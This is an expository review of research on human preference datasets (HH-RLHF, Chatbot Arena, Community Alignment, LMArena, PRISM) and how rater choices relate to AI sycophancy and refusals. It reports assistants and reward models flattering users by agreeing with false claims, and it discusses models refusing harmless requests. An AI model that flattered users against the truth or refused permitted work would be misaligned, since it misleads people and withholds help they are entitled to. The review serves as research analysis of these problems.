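In a conflict pair, one reply is truer and the other matches the user's beliefs better, so the fitted model subtracts one weight from the other. Both weights are positive, and an effect of 6 points corresponds to log-odds of about 0.24, so the truer reply should win between 44% and 56% of the time if the replies are otherwise equal. Raters who put truth first would choose it far more often. But the 44% to 56% range assumes that agreement matters equally whether the user is right or wrong, and the model has no term that would reveal a difference.

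Sharma and colleagues' method also shrinks every weight, much as the Lasso did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. If the features are unrelated to one another, a weight falls by roughly

$$\frac{4}{n\,b\,v}$$

where n is the number of comparisons, v is the share of them in which the replies differ on that feature, and b, which sets the strength of the shrinkage, is 0.01. A feature that differs in half of the pairs loses about 0.05, while one that differs in a tenth of them loses about 0.27, more than the largest effect in the paper. If GPT-4 seldom saw a difference in truthfulness, the model would understate how much raters cared about it, and the same goes for agreement.

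On Anthropic's helpfulness task, raters wrote the requests themselves, so a reply that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. A rater who mistakenly believes that bats are blind will think a reply that says so is true. In choosing that reply, the rater may be trying to follow Anthropic's instruction to reward honesty, even though the choice looks like a preference for flattery.

### Choosing between a correction and a persuasive error

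Sharma and colleagues partly separated these two possibilities in another experiment. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and the rest suggested by GPT-4 and then checked. For each one, a model wrote one reply that agreed with the mistaken user and another that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair. None of them had stated the misconception themselves, and they could not look anything up.

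The raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The easiest group included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. These raters had no obvious reason to want the user's view confirmed. When they chose the wrong reply, it was probably because they did not know the facts and found the reply convincing, so the experiment is better evidence that raters miss errors than that they prefer agreement.

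To make the agreeing replies as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. Ordinary preference data would rarely contain such persuasive errors, although a model trained hard against a reward model might learn to produce them.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released in 2023, scored a reply that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so the reward model may have been rewarding detail. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The design partly explains that result, because the researchers defined the hardest misconceptions as those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true,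 and a reward model from the same project could well share Claude 2's mistakes.

### Sorting agreement by whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took up the question that the regression could not answer. The researchers, at Meta, compared three datasets:

- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published comparisons;
- Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies from competing models;
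- Community Alignment, in which raters from five countries choose among four replies, and which its creators designed for studying diverse values.

Sheynin and two of the other researchers also helped create Community Alignment, which is worth knowing because it shows the least preference for agreement.

Their grader, a language model, first labels each claim a user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then scores how each reply treats the claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The grader flags a reply for inappropriate agreement if the reply fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback.

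To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies for inappropriate agreement. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 (92%). In the other 24, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority did not, so it probably overstates how common the fault is. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, which may make the standard look clearer than it is. On a further 99 examples labelled by five people, the grader was 92.9% accurate.

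Both tests concern the yes-or-no flag, but the study's main results use the 0-to-6 score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues regraded many of the pairs with two other language models. Any two of the three graders gave the same answer about which reply was more agreeable, or whether they were tied, in only 54% to 61% of cases. By all three graders' scores, however, preferred replies were more agreeable on average in every dataset. The direction of these differences is therefore fairly reliable, though their exact sizes are uncertain.

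The table gives the main results, with the four-way choices in Community Alignment converted into pairs. The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points | More agreeable when replies differ |
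|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, and in the two older datasets it is at least modest. It is also similar in size to the 6-point effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression. Raters chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which is slightly stronger if anything, but the regression held other qualities of the replies fixed and the 59% figure is not adjusted for them. The two studies therefore agree reasonably well about what Anthropic's raters chose, but they differ over whether to call it sycophancy.

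Ties explain much, but not all, of the gap between Community Alignment and the other datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that the chosen reply was the single most agreeable of the four only 5.3% of the time. Raters choosing at random would produce the same figure if about 21% of the sets had a single most agreeable reply, so the figure alone is not strong evidence that raters don't prefer agreement.

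### Where the preference for agreement appears

Dividing the comparisons by the kind of claim gives a less uniform picture. These are some of the margins, in percentage points:

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
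| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery and teach it to models. In HH-RLHF, for example, the margin in favour of agreement is large for valid claims and small for invalid moral claims. Raters who put truth first would also favour agreement with valid claims, so the overall margin exaggerates any sycophancy.

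The argument works less well for Chatbot Arena. There, the largest margin in the table is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is least appropriate. A voter who describes a quarrel and asks who was right may prefer the reply that takes their side. Margins in Chatbot Arena rose with the potential harm of agreeing wrongly, from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while in HH-RLHF they fell from 12.5 to 2.9. OpenAI told the raters evaluating InstructGPT to take extra care with the truth in high-stakes domains, but Chatbot Arena's voters received no such instruction.

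Some of these differences are also less certain than their reported precision implies. The researchers report a figure for any group with more than 100 comparisons. Even with only 100, a margin of +23.4 would be clearly above zero. A margin of −2.3 would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to be clearly below zero if 70% of them were ties, as in Community Alignment overall. It is therefore safer to say that Community Alignment raters showed no clear preference for agreement on such claims than that they penalised it. On invalid *factual* claims, American raters in the same dataset favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points.

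The categories are also imperfect. A Chatbot Arena conversation contains about 2.5 claims on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues label each conversation by its least valid claim, but it can belong to several subject areas. A conversation might therefore count as "invalid" because of a factual mistake and as "moral" because of a separate, reasonable judgement.

### What raters chose when agreement and accuracy conflicted

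The flags for inappropriate agreement are a more direct test than the margins. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that in HH-RLHF, only the preferred reply was flagged in 8.8% of pairs, and only the other reply in 6.4%. They emphasise the small size of this difference, which is mainly due to how few pairs had exactly one flagged reply. In those pairs, raters chose the unflagged reply only 42% of the time. Raters who noticed every such fault and put truth first would have chosen it every time.

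The same calculation works for inappropriate pushback, where agreement and accuracy favour the same reply. The table shows how often raters chose the reply without the fault when only one reply had it.

| Dataset | One reply wrongly agreed | One reply wrongly pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 42% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 45% | 74% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 61% |

In every dataset, raters did better when the sounder reply was also the agreeable one. A rough version of the weighted sum separates the two influences. If w_S is the weight on soundness and w_A the weight on agreement, the log-odds of choosing the sounder reply are

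$$w_S + w_A \quad \text{for wrong pushback}, \qquad w_S - w_A \quad \text{for wrong agreement}$$

For Chatbot Arena, the unrounded shares give log-odds of 1.05 and −0.21, which yield weights of 0.42 for soundness and 0.63 for agreement. In Community Alignment, both weights are roughly 0.2. In HH-RLHF, agreement has a weight of 0.34 and soundness only 0.02.

These numbers are only a guide, because they don't account for length, detail or any other differences between two replies. The near-zero weight in HH-RLHF is also in tension with the positive effect of truthfulness that Sharma and colleagues found in the same data. If the grader assigned some flags at random, raters' true behaviour would be further from an even split than the table shows. Random mistakes could not turn a strong preference for correct replies into a slight preference for wrongly agreeable ones, but a grader that mislabelled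 warmth as agreement could shift the result in that direction.

The flags also don't show what raters knew. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the person judging the replies is usually the person who made the claim. People rarely state things they know are false, so many of these raters probably thought the agreeing reply was also accurate. Marking the false claims and letting these raters choose again would test this.

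Anthropic asked its raters to reward honesty, so a rater who knowingly chose a false reply because it was agreeable would be going against the instructions. The same choice would not break any instruction in Chatbot Arena, where voters were free to choose whichever reply they liked.

### What a reward model could learn from correct choices

Bhattacharjee and colleagues allow that preference data can cause sycophancy even if raters judge well. When most claims in a dataset are valid, raters are right to prefer responses that agree with them, but a model may learn to agree even when a claim is false.

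In the earlier dataset of 1,000 pairs, the user is right 800 times and every rater chooses the truthful reply, so the agreeing reply wins 80% of the time. A reward model that can recognise agreement but cannot check facts will learn to favour agreement by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points under the Bradley-Terry model, even when the user is wrong. This happens because the reward model cannot tell when the user is right, even though no rater made a mistake or liked being flattered.

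If the reward model could recognise which claims were false, the same ratings would teach it to favour correction in those cases. Adding more pairs with false claims would also help, because with 500 true claims and 500 false ones, agreement alone would not predict which response raters preferred. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend that developers check the mix of claims and rebalance it before training. They did not train a model on the human preference data, so they have not shown how much the mix matters in practice.

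They also suggest collecting data differently, because the three projects gave people different roles. An Arena voter chooses the reply they like, while someone judging for Community Alignment may think more about values. This could explain part of the difference between the datasets, but so could the choice of prompts. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appear in 37.0% of the Community Alignment examples, compared with 13.3% in HH-RLHF and 9.8% in Chatbot Arena. Language is a less likely explanation, since the margin remains small (+0.7 points) in the English part of Community Alignment alone.

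### Comforting words and accepted premises

Requests for personal advice often contain no claim that anyone can check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, therefore define sycophancy in this setting as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain. Their method, called ELEPHANT, has GPT-4o judge whether a reply does things such as:

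- reassure the user emotionally;
- use indirect language, with hedges and suggestions instead of instructions;
- recommend only indirect action, such as ways of coping, when something firmer may be needed;
- accept the user's framing without questioning its premises.

Cheng and colleagues applied these measures to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets (PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys). Preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. The two groups did not differ in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a later version of the study covers four datasets and again finds more social sycophancy in preferred replies, though the differences are small.

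Cheng and colleagues classify validation and indirect language as matters of expression, and indirect action and framing as matters of content. The raters therefore seem to have preferred a gentler manner, without clearly preferring replies that leave a bad premise unchallenged. Someone who asks how to become more fearless after nearly being hit by a car might reasonably prefer a reply that acknowledges the shock and explains why some fear is useful. That reply scores as validating even though it corrects the user.

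Later work supports reading the validation measure cautiously. *FIGS* (2026) points out that it responds to any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. In one of that paper's tests, the measure flagged both replies, and only the framing measure distinguished them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that language models sometimes counted sympathy for someone else in the story as validation of the user. A reply that tells the user to consider how hurt their sister must feel could then count as flattery, even though it challenges the user.

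In the original study, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on every measure, across 750 examples. This shows that GPT-4o applied the definitions as the researchers intended, but not that every reply meeting them was *excessively* kind. If rating instructions call for empathy, choosing the gentler of two equally sound replies would be correct.

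Instructions can also define kindness in a way that discourages correction. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. None of the criteria mentioned sycophancy, but those for supportiveness rewarded replies that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

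Language models, not people, then applied the criteria to train a small assistant. Averaged over the 20 values, the assistant agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised a value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment cannot show how human raters would respond, but a person who faithfully followed the criteria for social harmony would have to prefer some false replies, and the instruction would be the cause of that departure from truthfulness.

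### Sycophancy before preference training

Even when an assistant is plainly sycophantic, the ratings used to train it may not be the cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public concern about sycophancy. That concern shows how people judged the model's behaviour, but not what caused it. User ratings are an obvious possible cause, because a thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, not whether the user's claim was right. To find out how much such ratings contribute, a developer would have to train the same model with and without them and compare how often each version agrees with false claims.

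In a related comparison, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, for sycophancy before and after preference training. This was possible because the developers had released versions from each stage of training. On the three tests used, models that had learned only from ordinary text and example answers already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the others.

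Yang and colleagues also looked at the preference data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, and measured how strongly different texts produced it. Preferred replies produced it more strongly than rejected ones in all three model families, which is consistent with a mild reward for agreement. But the example answers produced it about as strongly on average, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

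The models tested are fairly small, and commercial assistants may differ. Past ratings could also have had an indirect effect, because other preference-trained models wrote many of the example answers. Sharma and colleagues had already noticed that Claude 2 was somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. They added that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, but that the sycophancy remained.

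## Choices made without a ranking of criteria: LMArena and PRISM

OpenAI and Anthropic gave their raters some guidance on what to judge, so it is hard to know how the same people would have chosen without it. Two large datasets come closer to showing this. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for whichever answer they like. PRISM, an academic project, asked people what they wanted from an assistant and then had them rate answers without defining a good one. Neither project ranked the criteria, so raters had no prescribed order to depart from, but their choices can still serve as a comparison for datasets whose raters had more guidance.

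### Voting on LMArena

On LMArena, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed a release of 57,477 such comparisons, about 86% of which had a single prompt and two answers. Pasch warns that people choose to take part, so they may not resemble the users of ordinary assistants.

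LMArena voters write their own prompts and, unlike Anthropic's red-teamers, presumably want them answered. For example, someone who asks for a violent story may well want to read it.

Researchers still use these votes in 2026 to train reward models and rank assistants. The rankings use Elo scores computed from the votes, so voters' tastes affect which models look best.

### Letting a program find the features

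Sharma and colleagues chose their 24 features in advance, so they could not discover a preference they had not thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to find the features in seven datasets: LMArena, PRISM, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, upvoted Reddit comments, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the mixture used to train Tülu 3.

An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other captures how the two answers differ, but a person can't read the result. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder compresses this difference into 32 numbers and approximately rebuilds the difference from them. On average it can use only four of the 32 for any one pair, so each number tends to represent one recurring kind of difference, such as whether an answer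 contains a list. The number's sign shows which answer has more of the feature.

Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a given number is large and writes a short description of what separates the answers. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate significantly with the number. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how each feature relates to people's choices, holding the difference in answer length constant.

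On LMArena, the features achieved 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF, where much of what predicts raters' choices is still unexplained. To check whether the features meant anything to raters, Movva and colleagues compared them with the written explanations that some people in Community Alignment gave for their choices. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four most active features in that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The researchers caution that a feature can predict choices without having caused them.

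The method provides almost no evidence of how much raters valued accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. LMArena's voters may have cared a great deal about accuracy, but it is missing from the lists of features because the researchers could not measure it.

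### The size of the vote against refusals

The table lists some of the features that concern refusing or engaging with a request. The third column shows the change in an answer's predicted win rate, in percentage points, and the last shows the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
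| LMArena | Contains no sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
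| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |

Refusing had the largest effect of any feature on LMArena. The figure of −31 compares pairs in which the first answer shows more of the feature with pairs in which the second does. If refusing answers win a share p of the votes, the other answers win 1 − p, and

$$p - (1 - p) = -0.31$$

gives p ≈ 0.35. A refusing answer therefore won about one vote in three, leaving out ties and holding length constant.

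Pasch found a much stronger effect. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand, used them to train a classifier that was 88% accurate, and applied it to 49,938 single-prompt comparisons. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, lost 51% and tied the rest, which gives them about 14% of the votes that had a winner. Ordinary answers won 36% and lost 33%. When an ethical refusal competed directly with an ordinary answer, it won only 4% of the time.

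The two studies probably differ because they measured different things. Movva and colleagues' feature was active in 16% of pairs, but a separate check found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature must also pick up milder reluctance. Movva and colleagues also held length constant, while Pasch's raw win rates include any penalty refusals received for being short. The studies also used different releases of the votes.

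To see what voters preferred to a refusal, Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the feature was strongest. In one, a user asked for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash and hinted heavily that she had eaten the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy, the other declined because of the implied harm, and the voter chose the comedy. Several other requests were sexual, including some that almost any developer would want a model to refuse. The researchers say that the refusals in these pairs were correct and the other answers were often unsafe, but that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

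Some voters also seem to have wanted sexual content, rather than just disliking refusals. Answers without sexual descriptions still did worse after Movva and colleagues removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing would score 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it systematically favoured unsafe answers. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills such as maths. The reversal also changed the ranking of assistants, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gaining 112 Elo points, enough to raise its expected share of wins against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to about 66%.

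Reversing a vote corrects it only if the refusal was right. Someone who thinks the survivor story was harmless fiction would say that the voter chose well and that training on the reversed label makes the model refuse too much.

### Whether the refusals were mistaken

Pasch offers some evidence on this by running OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic filter for content such as hate, violence and illegal activity, on every prompt that had received an ethical refusal. The filter flagged nothing in 1,859 of 2,655 cases (70%). Many of the unflagged prompts were light-hearted or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes or for ways to cheat in a video game. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early instructions would both give raters good reason to reject a refusal of such a prompt, since an answer would help the user and harm nobody.

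The 70% figure is not a count of mistaken refusals, because a filter can miss a politely worded dangerous request or flag violent fiction that a model could reasonably write. To count mistakes, people would have to read the prompts and decide, under a stated policy, which ones a model should have answered.

Mistaken refusals explain only part of the penalty, because voters usually preferred the other answer even when the request looked harmful. On flagged prompts, refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43%, so they won about one in five of the votes that had a winner, compared with about one in nine on unflagged prompts. Pasch also reports results by category of flagged content, but two pairs of categories have identical win, loss and tie rates, which suggests a copying error.

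Longer ethical refusals also won more often, with a win rate 9 points higher for each standard deviation of length. Longer refusals are more likely to contain reasons or alternatives, though Pasch did not measure these directly. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, far more than outright refusals did. Anthropic had told its raters to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones, and LMArena's voters showed a similar preference without that instruction.

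In the experiments in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. Response style explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a response, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. So even when people judge a response's ethics instead of its usefulness, they may react mostly to how the model treats the user.

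*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared refusals with invented answers, which is closer to a conflict between honesty and apparent helpfulness. People were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with invented ones and least with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Preferring invented answers to refusals would be a striking priority if people knew the answers were invented, but otherwise it would be another case of people missing errors.

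Ordinary chat logs, where users see no rival answer beside a refusal, also contain signs that users dislike being refused. Because models choose their words partly at random, the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used such logs to compare how often users sent another message in each case. Among 13 combinations of model and user group with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal clearly lowered the rate in seven, by 3 to 17 percentage points, and had no clear effect in six. Some groups of users therefore do dislike refusals, but the dislike is less uniform than the LMArena votes suggest.

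Refusals can also affect which prompts appear in the data. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, modelled LMArena users as choosing both whether to write a risky prompt and which answer to prefer. They found that proprietary models gave better answers overall but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete on risky prompts. If people write more of these prompts when they expect an answer, the votes will overrepresent users who particularly dislike refusals.

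### What PRISM asked people

PRISM lets researchers compare what people say they value with how they rate answers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Before using any model, participants scored how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100.

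Of these people, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They could talk about anything, about something that reflected their values, or about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and participants placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards, they scored its first answer on the same qualities and rated how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

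Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM raters no guideline on what makes a good answer, because they wanted to record disagreement instead of removing it through training. Raters still had some guidance, since the survey named factuality, safety and helpfulness just before they began rating.

The table gives the average scores for these three qualities, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report them.

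| Quality | Importance stated in advance | Importance as a reason for choosing | How well the chosen answer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| Factuality | 88.7 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Safety | 80.5 | 72.1 | 85.1 |

On average, people gave helpfulness and factuality almost equal importance and safety somewhat less, both in advance and when explaining a choice. They scored each quality separately and never had to say which should take priority in a conflict, so the averages don't show that they put helpfulness first. The factuality item also used the phrase "factual and informative responses", which makes it harder to separate from helpfulness, because an informative answer is usually a helpful one.

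The chosen answers scored highest on safety, yet people gave safety the least weight as a reason for their choices. If most of the answers in a conversation were safe, safety would have done little to help people choose between them, however much they valued it.

### Whether stated priorities match ratings

Similar averages can hide large differences between individuals. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the importance people stated in the survey and the scores they gave after conversations. They suggest that the topic, the models or the task design may have interfered. The comparisons also relied entirely on people's own reports of their choices.

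Chen and colleagues used 29,347 answers to opening prompts to test whether people who put a quality relatively high on their own list rewarded it more in their ratings than others did. The result depended on how they measured the quality.

First, they used simple properties of the text. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, for safety they counted cautious phrases, and for helpfulness they measured how similar the answer was to the prompt. Averaged over seven qualities, people's stated priorities made almost no difference to the weight they gave these properties. The average effect was 0.09 points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), where one point is one step on the rating scale.

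The clearest individual result was for helpfulness. People who rated it as more important in absolute terms gave significantly more weight to relevance. People who rated it higher relative to their other priorities also tended to give relevance more weight, but this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

These properties are poor measures of the qualities they stand for. An answer full of names and dates can be entirely false, and the number of names and dates had almost no relationship with how factual people thought an answer was. The number of cautious phrases was no better at predicting perceived safety. Such measures would probably give a near-zero result even if everyone rated exactly as they said they would.

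Chen and colleagues then scored each *model* on each quality by averaging other participants' impressions. This time, people who stated a higher relative priority for a quality gave higher ratings to models that others thought were strong on it, with an average effect of 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities, the average effect was −0.06, so general differences in model quality are unlikely to explain the result.

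The effect is small compared with the 52 points that ratings spanned in a typical conversation. Length had a weight of 5.56 points per standard deviation, and people were never asked how much they valued it. Refusals and disclaimers lowered an answer's rating by 2.14 points per standard deviation, though by less in conversations about controversial subjects. Adding people's stated priorities to a general model also did not detectably improve its predictions of how they would rank new answers.

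Participants therefore seem to act on their priorities to some extent, but they rely on impressions that can be wrong. Longer answers seemed more factual to PRISM participants, so someone who sincerely puts facts first may reward a long answer, much as Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked errors in assertive ones. Researchers would have to check the facts in PRISM's answers independently to find out whether people who say they value factuality choose truer answers. Nobody appears to have done this as of October 2026, and Chen and colleagues list independent labelling as future work. Some of the mismatch could also be noise, since Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in PRISM.

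People may also think about safety more in general than in particular cases, since a person can care about safety and still find it irrelevant to most answers. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared PRISM's survey answers with the reasons raters gave for their choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Words related to safety appeared in 10.7% of the PRISM records and 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 records. For words related to fairness, the figures were 11.5% and 0.7%. This is only a hint, because the two groups had different tasks.

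Much of the 2026 work on PRISM concerns differences between individuals. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to study models trained for particular users. According to Chen and colleagues, the project re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later and found that training on a person's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's.

### What the comparison can show about instructions

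Instructions might explain why LMArena votes go against refusals while HH-RLHF raters favoured refusing violent or illegal requests. The HH-RLHF results fit the instructions for its two tasks, since raters asked about harm would be expected to mark down cooperation with harmful requests, and those asked about helpfulness to mark down deflection.

Instructions probably explain part of this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to say how much. Suppose two groups follow the same rule, preferring a refusal when a request is dangerous and an answer when it is harmless. If 70% of the refusals one group sees are responses to harmless requests, refusals will win 30% of its votes. If that share is only 10% for the other group, refusals will win 90%. The groups would appear to have opposite priorities even though they followed the same rule.

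The models matter for a similar reason, since people can only express a preference about something that varies between the answers. Movva and colleagues point out that PRISM and Community Alignment both told people to start conversations about their values. The two datasets still captured quite different preferences. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and they often differed in tone or in whether they engaged with the subject at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more often in content, such as luxury against budget travel.

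People who are not given a ranking of criteria do not all choose alike either. LMArena voters favoured an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in a comparison across five datasets. PRISM participants were also paid, often discussed subjects like abortion and religion, and read answers that the models had been told to keep to 50 words. Any of these conditions could make an informal tone less welcome.

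Randomly assigning raters to vote freely or to put safety first would isolate the effect of the instruction. But if raters voted on existing LMArena prompts, they would be judging responses to someone else's request. To match the original votes more closely, researchers could have people write their own prompts and then randomly assign the instruction before they vote.

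## Preference datasets scored against lists of written principles

Movva and colleagues used a program to find the features that predict people's choices. Researchers can also start from a list of written principles, such as "avoid harm" and "be helpful", and have a language model judge which of two answers follows each principle better. When principles favour different answers, the raters' choices imply a ranking of those principles. This method works on any existing preference dataset, even if the company has kept its rating instructions private. But the researchers usually choose the list, so raters who go against a principle may not be going against the developer's instructions.

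### From principles to a ranking

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used this method to study how much freedom raters have in deciding which answer is better. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project on training a model with public input. Some principles concern service to the user ("be helpful", "be obedient"), some concern harm ("avoid harm", "reject cruelty"), and others are political ("balance both sides", "protect free speech", "support democracy"). They applied all 21 to 2,354 pairs of answers from the test set of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF.

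For every pair and principle, GPT-4o picked the answer that followed the principle better, or neither if the difference was unclear or the principle was irrelevant. The researchers also swapped the order of the answers and excluded cases in which this affected the verdict, 0.7% of Anthropic's data and 3% of PKU's. Each pair then belongs to one of three groups:

- consensus, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other;
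- conflict, where at least two principles favour different answers;
- indifference, where no principle favours either answer.

Let s_c be +1 if principle c favours the first answer, −1 if it favours the second and 0 if it favours neither. Let h be +1 or −1 for the rater's own choice. Buyl and colleagues measure the priority of one principle over another by how often the rater sides with it when the two conflict:

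$$PS_{c>c'} = P(h\,s_c = 1 \mid s_c\,s_{c'} = -1)$$

They then give each principle a single weight w, chosen so that the gaps between weights fit all these shares as closely as possible:

$$PS_{c>c'} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_c - w_{c'})}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, but with principles competing instead of answers. Principles that conflict more often count for more in the fit.

In one of the published examples, a user asks how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. The first reply calls this a big question and asks how belief in God can be good for the friend. The second asks how the user wants to persuade them. The rater chose the first reply. GPT-4o judged that the first reply better followed "balance both sides" and "avoid harm", and that the second better followed "be helpful" and "be obedient".

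s is +1 for "balance both sides" and "avoid harm", −1 for "be helpful" and "be obedient", and 0 for the other 17 principles, while h is +1. The pair contains four conflicts, because each of the first two principles opposes each of the second two. The rater sided with one of the first two in all four conflicts. The choice doesn't show which of those two matters more, because they favour the same reply.

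Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict in 100 pairs, including this one, and raters side with "avoid harm" in 70. If these were the only two principles, their weights would differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With 21 principles, each weight also has to fit that principle's conflicts with the others, so the final gap may be different.

### What Anthropic's raters seemed to put first

Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. Each principle favored neither response in more than half of the pairs in both datasets, so much of the list had little bearing on most choices.

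When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won or lost every conflict.

This ranking is close to what Anthropic asked for, which suggests that these raters mostly followed their instruction. Raters on the harmlessness task had to pick the more harmful reply, so helpfulness should have counted for little. The full text of the free speech principle opposes censorship "even when confronted with potentially harmful or offensive content", so a rater judging harm would often have to go against it.

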